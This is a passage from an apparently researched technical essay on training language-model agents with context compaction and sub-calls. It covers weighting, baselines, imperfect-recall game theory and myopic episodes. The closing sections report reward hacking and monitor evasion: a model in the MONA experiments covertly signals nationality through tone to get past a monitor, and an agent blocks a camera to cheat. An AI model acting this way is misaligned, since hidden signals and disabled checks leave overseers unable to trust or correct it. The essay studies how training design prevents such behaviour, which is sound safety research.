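| GSPO, no compaction | 47.0 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 66.0 |
| GSPO with compaction | 55.0 | 55.7 | 42.3 | 48.0 | 65.0 |
| Corrected version | 61.6 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.7 |

The corrected version did better than ordinary GSPO with compaction on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 10.7 points. Pang and colleagues credit both the new weights and a change in clipping, but they introduced the two together, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

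Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of 1/*K* weighting in Traverse. Weighting by length makes every token in a rollout count equally, while 1/*K* weighting makes every piece count equally. Glasseek also compacts automatically when the context passes a fixed length, so its agent can't learn to stop compacting. Together, the two studies suggest that training on all pieces can work, but neither isolates the conditions it needs.

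### Short summaries with large effects

A summary may contain few tokens but determine much of what the agent does next. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote a coding agent's summaries, the agent solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst of three summarizers and 55.5% with the best. Weighting all tokens equally therefore gives summaries little influence on the training update relative to their importance.

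Shao and colleagues, who introduced FoldAct in December 2025, call this problem "gradient dilution". If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they supply roughly 10% of the training signal. FoldAct gives summaries a separate loss and their own rewards. A summary gets +0.2 if the agent used it in a successful attempt, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it before finding any information.

Separating the losses for summaries and actions may have little effect by itself. In the printed formula, both losses sum over their tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so before clipping they add up to the single loss they replace, unless summaries and actions have different advantages. The extra rewards make the advantages differ, but the positive one still depends on the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish good summaries from bad ones when an attempt succeeds by luck.

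FoldAct also raises the concern that a changed summary changes what the model sees later. Suppose an update makes the model leave sources out of its summaries. After the next compaction, it has to work from contexts without sources, which it may never have seen in training. Poor summaries can then lead to poor actions and even worse updates.

Shao and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that this violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning. Agents' actions normally affect what they observe next, and the gradient in the MATPO derivation allows for it. The difficulty arises when software reuses old rollouts. The updated model would have written different summaries and so worked in different contexts, but the usual token-by-token ratios compare probabilities only in the old contexts.

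FoldAct adds a *consistency loss*, which penalizes the model for choosing differently with the summary than it would with the full history. Without this loss, the model began to produce long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173; with it, training stayed stable. The loss had a smaller effect on final scores. Exact-match accuracy rose from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and barely changed on PopQA, which asks about less well-known facts (29.2% to 29.0%).

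Training was more stable with the consistency loss but much slower. A step took about 934 seconds with the loss and 98 without it, because the model had to process the full history again. FoldAct doesn't test the separate summary loss on its own, so the contribution of that loss is unknown.

### Rewarding a summary for what it preserves

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a similar comparison to give each summary its own reward. After a compaction, the model continues from the short context. The software then calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same tokens with the original, long context. If the summary kept everything that mattered, the two probabilities should be similar.

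Let *a<sub>j</sub>* be the *j*-th of the *n* tokens the model writes before the next compaction or the end of the task. If *p*<sub>short</sub> and *p*<sub>full</sub> are its probabilities with the short and the full context, the estimated *distortion* is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_{\text{short}}(a_j)}{p_{\text{full}}(a_j)}$$

The gradient of the average distortion has two parts, because the model can reduce distortion either by writing a better summary or by acting differently after reading it. RECAP therefore adds two signals to the ordinary advantage from the final answer:

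$$A_{\text{summary}} = -\hat{D} - b, \qquad A_j = \log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(a_j)}{p_{\text{short}}(a_j)}$$

Every token of the summary gets the first signal. The baseline *b* is the average score of summaries at the same compaction number in other attempts at the task. Each later token gets the second signal, which the software scales down by *n*. Suppose the model gave a token it chose a probability of 0.2 after reading the summary. If it would have given that token 0.6 with the full history, the signal is log 3 ≈ +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If it would have given the token 0.05, the signal is about −1.39. A weight λ sets how much both signals count relative to the final answer.

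Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token limit and tested the two signals separately. Their software averages over all tokens in a rollout before averaging over rollouts, so the number of cuts doesn't change a rollout's weight.

| Signals added to GRPO | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | Summary length, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 46.8% | 1,146 tokens |
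| For summaries only | 56.7% | 47.9% | 1,788 tokens |
| For later actions only | 60.3% | 47.1% | 468 tokens |
| Both | 62.8% | 51.1% | 709 tokens |

Rewarding only the summaries made them much longer on the research questions and slightly lowered accuracy. A longer summary can preserve more of the original behavior without helping with the task. The two signals worked better together than separately.

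The size of the gain is uncertain. On BrowseComp-Plus, RECAP's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across four evaluation runs, nearly as large as its lead over GRPO. On the software tasks, the result depended heavily on λ. The researchers tried four values and used a separate validation set to choose 0.03. The other three values gave test scores of 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8%, so two of the four did no better than GRPO.

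RECAP also blurs the distinction between compaction and delegation. It prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another agent", and the next context begins with a statement that another agent started the work. The training calculation would be the same if the prompt described the summary as the model's note to itself.

### Applying the lessons to sub-calls

The same arithmetic of weights and baselines applies to sub-calls. A main thread with four sub-calls produces five pieces, so its rollout's share of the batch in the earlier example would rise to 5/12. Averaging over pieces would give more weight to attempts that delegate more, whether they succeed or fail. Recursive Agent Optimization's depth weighting corrects a related imbalance between the levels of a tree.

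It is less clear whether a model could learn to stop branching the way Traverse's agent stopped sealing, because none of the experiments described here vary the averaging rule in a branching system. Context-Folding's agent opened slightly more branches after training with plain GRPO, which suggests that broadcasting alone doesn't cause the collapse, though Context-Folding also averages over tokens instead of pieces.

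In a branching rollout, the closest equivalent to training only the last piece is training only the main thread, which writes the final answer. The main thread also writes the instructions for its sub-calls, so this update includes the decisions to delegate, whereas Traverse's update skips the successful decisions to seal. Training only the main thread improved recursive language models but slightly lowered accuracy in the LEAD-RL experiment.

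Return messages resemble summaries, since they are short and determine what the main thread knows. If A's message in the bridge rollout has 20 tokens, it makes up 2% of the 1,000 trained tokens. RECAP's method could in principle reward the message separately, by comparing what the main thread writes after reading it with what the thread would have written after reading A's whole search. Jiang and colleagues leave combining the method with recursive sub-agents to future work.

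Such a reward would measure how faithfully a message reports the sub-call's work, but not whether that work is correct. Suppose A misreads a web page and reports the wrong year. If the main thread would have accepted A's conclusion after reading the whole search, the message causes little distortion and earns a good score. Catching the mistake would still require checking the answer against the correct year.

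## When one agent and several agents are the same training problem

The table below compares the main designs by what goes into training. The last row adds *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which describes a main agent that learns to direct fixed sub-agents. The ReSum row covers pieces separated by summaries. These pieces are not sub-calls, but they raise the same question.

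| System | What a sub-call sees | Reward for its tokens | Does the update include it? | How training weights the pieces | What the developers call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding | The main thread up to the branch | Final answer, with penalties | Yes | Every token in the group equally | One trajectory, or a kind of multi-agent system |
| MATPO | Its subtask and a recap of the question | Final answer and tool-call format, shared | Yes | Tokens equally within a rollout, then rollouts equally | Multi-agent-in-one-model |
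| AsyncThink | Its sub-query | Final answer and concurrency, shared | Yes | The whole rollout as one unit | An organization of agents |
| ThreadWeaver | All main-thread text so far | Final answer and speed, shared | Yes | Every token once | Threads inside one trajectory |
| Recursive language model with GRPO | Text that the main thread's code passes on | None | No | Main thread only | One language model, with sub-agents |
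| Recursive Agent Optimization | The goal its parent wrote | Success on its own task, sometimes with a bonus | Yes | Every depth equally | Recursive agents |
| ReSum | The question and a summary | Final answer, shared | Yes | Every piece equally | One agent, several training "episodes" |
| Kimi K2.5 | Its assigned subtask | None | No, it runs on a frozen copy | Main thread only | An agent swarm |

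### Kimi K2.5: sub-agents as part of the environment

Moonshot's sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. The training update excludes everything they write and treats their reports to the main agent as observations.

*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that a single final score is a noisy signal for any one sub-agent. The second is that training all the agents together can be unstable, because the main agent would have to keep adjusting to sub-agents that change with every update.

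Freezing the sub-agents makes training the main agent an ordinary single-agent problem. The sub-agents' weights are constants, so the gradient for the main agent's tokens is complete. By contrast, training only the main thread of a recursive language model leaves out part of the gradient when the updated model also answers the sub-calls.

The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

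The last term scores the final result. The other two reward parallel work and finished subtasks, and their weights, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, fall to zero during training. The parallel-work reward counteracts "serial collapse", in which the main agent reverts to working alone. The subtask reward, like the delegation bonus in Recursive Agent Optimization, credits the caller when its sub-calls succeed.

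Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps* in each attempt. This count is the main agent's steps plus, for each group of parallel sub-agents, the steps of the slowest one. Suppose A needs three steps to find its bridge's opening date and B needs six. If the main agent starts both in one step and then answers in another, the total is (1 + 6) + 1 = 8. Running them one after the other takes (1 + 3) + (1 + 6) + 1 = 12. Padding A's search to six steps would raise AsyncThink's concurrency reward, but it gains nothing here because the parallel total stays at 8.

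On broad web searches, the swarm had an item-level F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. Item-level F1 combines the share of required items that an agent finds with the share of its returned items that are correct. Because both comparisons are with a single agent, they don't measure the effect of freezing the sub-agents.

### What has to match

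For a given rollout, the methods in the table that use reinforcement learning all make an update of roughly this form, before clipping:

$$g = \sum_k w_k\,(R_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)$$

Each generated token *y<sub>k</sub>* has a context *c<sub>k</sub>*, a reward *R<sub>k</sub>*, a baseline *b<sub>k</sub>* and a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. The tokens of a frozen or skipped sub-call have a weight of zero.

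The bridge rollout can be described as a single trajectory or as three agents. Both descriptions give the same update if they use the same model weights θ for every call, one common reward, the same weight per token and the same baseline, and if both pair each token with the context the model had when it wrote that token. As in the MATPO derivation, grouping the terms by piece doesn't change their total.

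This standard is strict because it requires every update to match. Two methods whose updates differ but agree on average still optimize the same objective, though one may learn faster.

### Changing one condition at a time

Giving each role its own weights stops A's experience from changing how the main thread plans. Mo and colleagues also write out this version of their objective, with the same reward for every model. Peshkin and colleagues proved that, even with separate weights, the gradient is the same whether one central learner or several separate learners compute it. Separate weights do let two calls with identical contexts behave differently.

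Replacing the common reward has larger consequences, because what raises one sub-call's reward can then lower another's. Suppose A and B share a limit of ten searches. If A's reward depends only on whether its own date is correct, training favors using nine searches to double-check that date, even if B then fails. With a common reward, training favors leaving enough searches for B.

Changing the weight per token changes how much each token's update counts, but not the goal of that update. For example, averaging within each piece first gives more weight to tokens in short pieces. The weighted sum is then generally no longer the gradient of the success rate, so training can settle on different behavior.

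Changing the baseline often changes only the noise in the update. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can favor one role over another. Suppose half of a group's attempts succeed, but the failed ones use more workers. If workers form their own comparison group, fewer than half of them belong to successful attempts, so their rewards have a smaller standard deviation than the planners'. Each unit of reward then gets more weight in the workers' part of the update than in the planners' part.

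Probability ratios matter when the model has changed since it produced a rollout. Sun and colleagues, for example, allow rollouts from a version of the model up to five training steps old. They compute a separate ratio for each token, so it doesn't matter where one agent ends and another begins. Methods that compute one average ratio for a whole sequence need a definition of what counts as a sequence.

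Suppose B's tokens have become 2% more likely on average (geometric mean) since the rollout, while those of A and the main thread haven't changed. The ratio for the whole rollout is then 1.02<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 1.012. The table shows which tokens stop contributing to a positive update under two clipping limits.

| Upper clipping limit | One ratio per piece | One ratio per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | B only | All three pieces |
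| 1.015 | B only | None |

Giving the critic more information than the acting call has can also change the update. Multi-agent learning research often gives the critic every agent's information during training, while each agent acts using only its own. Suppose A and B run in parallel, A finds its date 80% of the time and B 50%, and the final answer is right only if both succeed. A critic given only A's starting context predicts a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while one also given B's result predicts 0.8 if B succeeded and 0 if it failed.

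| What happened | A's advantage, critic sees only A's context | A's advantage, critic also sees B's result |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B succeeds | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| A succeeds, B fails | −0.4 | 0 |
| A fails, B succeeds | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| A fails, B fails | −0.4 | 0 |

With either critic, A's advantage averaged over B's results is +0.1 when A succeeds and −0.4 when A fails. The better-informed critic mostly removes noise, since B's failure no longer lowers A's advantage. This works because A can't influence B's result. If the critic's input included something that A's message had influenced, such as the main thread's next step, subtracting the baseline could remove some of the credit A deserved.

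### A player who forgets

Game theorists faced a version of this problem in bridge, a card game in which two partners win or lose together but can't see each other's hands. In their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated each partnership as one player. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Drawing room game* also calls the partners "in fact, a single player" and describes bridge as a game without complete memory. The single player knows one hand when acting from one seat and no longer knows it when acting from the other.

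Harold Kuhn made the idea of memory precise in 1953. An *information set* is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it knew or did, which means that all the situations in each information set follow from the same sequence of earlier information sets and actions.

For a language model, we can treat all the histories that produce the same context as one information set. An agent that keeps its entire history in one context has perfect recall, but a set of clean sub-calls has imperfect recall, because B's context can be the same whether A found 1932, found 1936 or never ran. Context-Folding also has imperfect recall, because later contexts leave out A's searches.

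The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, which models several people instead of one forgetful person. A *team* is a group whose members share a payoff but have different information, and the goal is to find the decision rule each member should follow. Decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs, extend this to a sequence of decisions in a changing environment. Each agent acts on its own observations, and all agents receive the same reward. A standard Dec-POMDP has a fixed set of agents, so Zhang adds actions that create and remove agents during a rollout.

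The same mathematics can describe a team and a forgetful player. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit John Isbell with an early version of this idea. In 1957, Isbell described the forgetful player as an organization whose agents share the same interests and act at different times. The agents' combined instructions correspond to the player's strategy. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance in teams. An agent may not know what its teammates did, or may not know whether they have acted.

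Forgetting also changes what a player can achieve by acting at random. A player can toss a coin once before the game and follow one of two complete plans, or toss a new coin at every decision. Kuhn proved that the two methods can produce the same results if the player has perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends the theorem to continuous choices and proves the converse.

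*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a forgetful soccer player. The player picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. If the player picks at random each time, the choices differ half the time. Using a single coin toss for both choices would make them match and still leave the goalkeeper unable to predict the side, but the player would have to remember the result.

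Parallel sub-calls normally sample their tokens independently, so they can fail to coordinate. If two of them receive the same prompt and each picks one of two sources at random, they pick the same source half the time. The main thread can prevent this by assigning each a different source.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced an example that is close to one model called twice with the same context. A driver has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for missing both and spending the night at a motel. The exits look identical, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

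The driver therefore needs one rule for both exits. If *p* is the probability of continuing, the expected payoff is

$$J(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2 \cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Always exiting has an expected payoff of 0, always continuing has 1, and tossing a coin has 1.25. The slope of *J* is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, so the best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

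The slope is the sum of the gains from continuing instead of leaving at each exit, weighted by the probability of reaching that exit. The driver always reaches the first exit, where continuing gains *p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 4 = 4 − 3*p*. The driver reaches the second exit with probability *p*, and continuing there loses 3, which contributes −3*p*. The total is 4 − 6*p*. We get the same slope whether we treat the driver as one player with one rule or treat the two visits as separate agents and add up what each could gain by changing its own choice.

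In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a general version of this result. At any information set, the payoff from changing an action just once, weighted by the chance of reaching each situation in the set, equals a partial derivative of the player's expected payoff. They call a strategy a *causal decision theory equilibrium* if no such one-time change helps. These equilibria are the points where a gradient method can stop. This is a deeper reason why the update doesn't depend on the number of agents when they share the reward and weights.

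The driver also shows how a small change in averaging can change the result. Treat each decision as one token and train with the broadcast reward minus the group's mean. If every decision counts equally, as in FoldGRPO's average over all tokens, training moves toward *p* = 2/3. If the software first averages within each attempt, as in MATPO's formula, leaving at the first exit gets a weight of 1 while each decision in a longer trip gets 1/2. For a large group, the expected update is then proportional to

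$$2 - 3p + \tfrac{1}{2}J(p) = 2 - p - \tfrac{3}{2}p^2$$

This is zero at *p* ≈ 0.87, where the expected payoff is only about 1.21. Each decision counts for less in a longer attempt, and subtracting the mean no longer cancels out. Both calculations use one model, one reward and the same two calls, so the number of agents doesn't cause the difference.

The example became famous for a puzzle about changing plans. Suppose the driver can't randomize and plans to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. On reaching an exit, the driver considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now therefore seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected since making the plan.

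The puzzle remains even when the driver can randomize, if the driver assumes that a new choice at this exit also applies at the other one. The only stable rule is then to continue with probability 4/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.19. This reasoning counts the effect at the second exit twice, once when the driver thinks ahead from the first exit and again on arrival at the second. If the driver instead treats the choice at the other exit as fixed, continuing with probability 2/3 is stable. Under that rule, the chance of being at the first exit is 3/5, and continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 8/5.

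In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the planning and action stages involve different considerations but don't conflict. According to *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry also hold that the driver can coordinate the two choices only while planning, before setting out. Training plays a similar role for a language model because it sets the probabilities for both calls before either begins.

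Itzhak Gilboa went further and described the driver as two agents, either of whom might act first. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, the payoff is 4 when the continuing agent acts first and 0 when the exiting agent does. Each order is equally likely, so the average payoff is 2. That is better than 4/3, but as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, a single rule can't produce it. Two sets of weights could, but labeling the calls "first" and "second" in their prompts would be better still, since one set of weights could then continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4.

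### A joint choice that no single call can improve

Gradient training can stop at a point where no call can do better by changing its choice alone, even though a different combination of choices may be much better. Suppose sub-calls A and B run in parallel, and each bridge opened to traffic before its official ceremony. The user wants to know which bridge opened to traffic first, but the main thread's prompts specify only "the opening date". The table gives the chance of a correct final answer.

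| | B reports traffic | B reports ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| A reports traffic | 100% | 20% |
| A reports ceremony | 20% | 60% |

If both report the ceremony, the chance is 60%. It falls to 20% if only one switches and rises to 100% if both do.

Calling A and B one agent doesn't remove the problem. If they share a policy that reports the traffic date with probability *x*, the expected reward is

$$J(x) = x^2 + 0.2\cdot 2x(1-x) + 0.6(1-x)^2 = 1.2x^2 - 0.8x + 0.6$$

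The slope is 2.4*x* − 0.8, which is negative when *x* is below 1/3. A model that initially reports the traffic date 20% of the time therefore learns to report it less often, and settles on the ceremony date. Two separate models that both start at 20% do the same.

Better information can solve this problem, but a new label can't. If B can see which date A reported, B does best by reporting the same kind of date. Once B has learned to do this, A's switch to the traffic date raises the chance from 60% to 100%. The main thread could also ask for the date the bridge opened to traffic. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein show that with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if the player can't gain by changing only the action at any one of the information sets the player reaches. With imperfect recall, a strategy can pass this test and still be poor.

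Finding the best joint strategy can be very hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* summarizes earlier results showing that even deciding whether one forgetful player can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect a method that is fast in every case. Problems with perfect recall don't have this difficulty if the full game tree is available. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, identify some easier team problems based on bidding in the card game bridge.

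Tewolde and colleagues compared solution methods on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, solved only tiny ones, so they looked instead for strategies that no single change improves. Regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, often found such strategies orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and the strategies it found had payoffs at least as high. The problems are small compared with training a language model, so the speed advantage may not carry over. Training could still get stuck in a poor joint choice, since this can happen even in the two-call example.

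### Does separate information make separate agents?

With shared weights and one outcome reward, there is a strong case for calling the whole rollout one agent. Training sets how every call will respond to every context before the rollout starts, and it uses one score for all those responses. A sub-call has no separate goal that could conflict with the final result. A model that loses part of its context can still be one agent, just as the driver who forgets an exit is still one driver. The bridge partnership is a harder example for this view, because the partners can be treated as one player even though they are two people.

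The opposing case defines an agent by what it can observe. Heymann and colleagues build on such a definition, which the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed in 1971. An agent has a set of possible actions and an *information field*, which contains the events it can observe before acting. The definition doesn't include rewards. Heymann and colleagues add players, each of whom can have several agents.

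By this definition, A and B are separate agents even if they share all their weights and rewards, because each has search results in its context that the other doesn't. This explains why two sub-calls can duplicate work or use incompatible kinds of date even when they share a reward. It also fits how engineers fix these problems, which is by passing on information or giving clearer instructions, usually without changing the reward.

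But the definition produces too many agents to settle the question by itself. When one person makes a decision at each of *T* points in time, Heymann and colleagues represent that person as *T* agents. An ordinary language model that writes 1,000 tokens in one context would then be 1,000 agents.

A more useful test is whether information accumulates. Heymann and colleagues express perfect recall as the condition that each successive agent knows everything the previous one knew and did. Tokens within one context satisfy this condition, so there is little reason to call them separate agents. Kuhn likewise regarded separate agents as unnecessary when a player has perfect recall, though he imagined one for each information set to make the idea easier to picture.

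This test separates agents differently from the usual labels. A clean sub-call starts without most of what the main thread knew, so it counts as a new agent from the start. A Context-Folding branch starts with everything in the main thread, so no information is lost until the branch returns and its searches are discarded. Compaction also discards information, so an agent continuing from its own summary would count as a new agent, though most researchers describe it as the same one.

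## What the distinction changes for episode limits and oversight

Several sub-calls can have separate information and still earn the same reward from the final answer. That shared reward matters for *myopic training*, the AI safety approach mentioned at the start, which limits a system's reward to a short episode so that it has no incentive to seek influence beyond that episode.

Sub-calls resemble short episodes because each has an assignment, a beginning and an end. Whether they are trained as short episodes depends on how the training method scores the tokens in each one.

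### Two meanings of "episode"

In "Two concepts of an 'episode'", a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two uses of the word. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers decide to call an episode, such as one game of chess. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the updates to the model. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update responds to anything that happens after July 1.

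What developers call an episode can differ from the incentivized episode. Suppose that each day an agent can either keep 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and that developers call each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give the points away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) used a game like this to test whether learning methods meant to be myopic are myopic in practice. According to Carlsmith, agents trained with simple policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, learned to keep the point. Yesterday's gift adds the same amount to today's reward whatever the agent does today, so on average it cancels out of the update.

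Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes learned to give about 90% of the time, even though it ignored rewards from later days. Suppose the agent gives throughout one stretch of days and keeps throughout another. Its average reward is close to 10 for giving and close to 1 for keeping, so its estimate is higher for giving.

The reinforcement learning methods for sub-calls described above use policy gradients, so separate rewards should be an effective episode limit. But if developers save several versions of a model and keep the one with the best final answers, they also select for sub-calls that help the main thread. Carlsmith thinks that this kind of selection, which happens outside the gradient updates, may be much weaker than the updates themselves.

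### Which later events can change a sub-call's reward?

Carlsmith's definition suggests testing any sub-call by asking which later events can change the reward its tokens receive. The table applies this test to sub-call A in the bridge example.

| How training scores A's tokens | Last event that can change A's reward | Can A earn reward by steering the main thread? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, broadcast to every piece | The final answer | Yes |
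| A's own subtask, checked when A returns | A's return, after any calls below it | No |
| Main thread's success, in place of a local check | The final answer | Yes |
| No score, because A runs on a frozen copy | None | No |

A fresh context doesn't change any of these rows. MATPO's workers start with clean contexts, but their reward depends on the final answer, so their incentivized episode continues after they return. Clearing the context limits what A can see, but training still responds to whatever consequences affect the reward. ReSum's training "episodes" share the final reward, so they are episodes only in the intuitive sense.

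With local checks, Recursive Agent Optimization keeps A's episode short because its update omits A's credit for helping the main thread. Including that credit would extend A's episode to the final answer.

The same method can produce different episodes, so its name isn't enough to identify which one applies. When no local check exists, Gandhi and colleagues allow the main thread's success to be used instead, which moves A from the second row of the table to the third. The timing of a check can matter too. If a program checked for A's finished item only at the end of a crafting game, a sibling could change A's reward by using up the item first.

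The baseline must also pass the test. Suppose A has a local reward, but the software subtracts the average main-thread reward over five attempts, including A's own. If A's message turns its main thread's failure into a success, the baseline rises by 0.2 and A's advantage falls by 0.2. Training would then slightly favor messages that make the main thread fail. Recursive Agent Optimization and SERA avoid this by averaging over only the other attempts.

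In SERA, tokens in the same call can belong to different episodes. Lyu and colleagues score most of a sub-call's text locally, but their delegation reward, which covers the text that starts a further call, depends on the whole task.

### Incentives and goals

The test identifies what training rewards, which may differ from the goals a model acquires. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time. Both goals might earn the same reward, and training might produce the long-term one because it is simpler, but the incentivized episode would still be ten minutes.

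Sub-calls could also acquire longer-term goals through shared weights. A's reward may be local, but the same model is also trained as the main thread, where its reward depends on the final answer. It might learn to aim for a good final answer and keep that aim when it acts as A. A's local reward wouldn't encourage this, but it wouldn't necessarily discourage it either.

Freezing sub-calls leaves a similar question open, because the frozen copy keeps whatever goals its earlier training produced. Researchers would have to test for such goals directly, for example by checking whether sub-calls with local rewards still word their messages to influence what the main thread does. The training experiments in the preceding sections mostly measured accuracy, speed and cost.

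### Recursion built on local judgments

Some AI safety researchers proposed recursive systems before today's agents existed, and they designed the training signal to be local. One of them, Paul Christiano, described an ideal called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers as that person would if they could also consult the machine. This creates an unlimited tree of consultations in which every answer reflects the person's own judgment.

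*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. An expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to reproduce the combined answer in one step. As it improves, its copies can help the expert with harder questions.

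Amplification uses no outside reward. The target answer to a question depends on the sub-calls made to answer it, not on what the caller does with the answer. Training therefore gives a copy no credit for steering its caller. Unlike the systems in the preceding sections, the trained model doesn't need to make sub-calls, because questions are split only to produce training data.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as models given ordinary training on correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a program split the questions in place of a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split real tasks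 well enough.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, makes a more general case for supervising process instead of outcomes. Ought proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own, then judging each component by how well it performs its role. In a literature review, one component might find candidate papers and another might check whether each study was a randomized trial.

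By this standard, a broadcast reward is outcome supervision. Recursive Agent Optimization falls somewhere in between, because each call has its own role but is rewarded based on whether it achieved a result, regardless of how.

### MONA: limited episodes with foresight

A purely local score can fail to reward useful work, such as reporting the month a bridge opened when the assignment asks only for the year. An overseer who realized that both bridges might have opened in the same year could reward A for including the month, without waiting to see what the main thread did.

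*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, uses this kind of foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Leaving out discounting, the methods choose action *i* to maximize

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r^A_i$$

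where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the immediate reward, the sum covers rewards for later actions, and *r<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Carlsmith doesn't count such predictions as lengthening the incentivized episode, because the later events themselves don't affect the update.

One experiment closely resembles a sub-call and its return message. A model read a loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

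With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also helped train the rewriting step. The model learned to covertly convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably but called for caution about an English applicant with identical finances. It then used this difference in tone to score higher than it could have without knowing nationality, while hardly ever triggering the monitor.

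With MONA, the model received the same rewards at each step, but the decision's reward didn't affect the training of the rewriting step. The model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's decisions became much less accurate and the MONA model's did not. For sub-calls, this suggests that a broadcast reward can teach a model to put hidden signals in return messages, and that separate episodes can prevent this.

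Freezing the model that makes the decision didn't solve the problem. In another version, the researchers let a frozen model finish each attempt and used its result to reward the rewriting step. The trained model learned to influence the frozen one through tone. An agent trained to direct frozen sub-agents, as in Kimi K2.5, could in principle learn to exploit them in the same way through its instructions.

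Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid game in which an agent should push one block into a hole but can score twice if it first blocks a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the original results from the released data, then replaced the exact approval scores with learned ones.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
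| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The low score in the last row is partly due to very short training, about 1,500 steps compared with around a million in the original. Because the agent rarely accomplished anything, the absence of cheating is weak evidence for learned approval.

### What local scores can cost

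Local scores can lower performance because they prevent a model from learning strategies whose value becomes clear only later. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts until later in the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and intend it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

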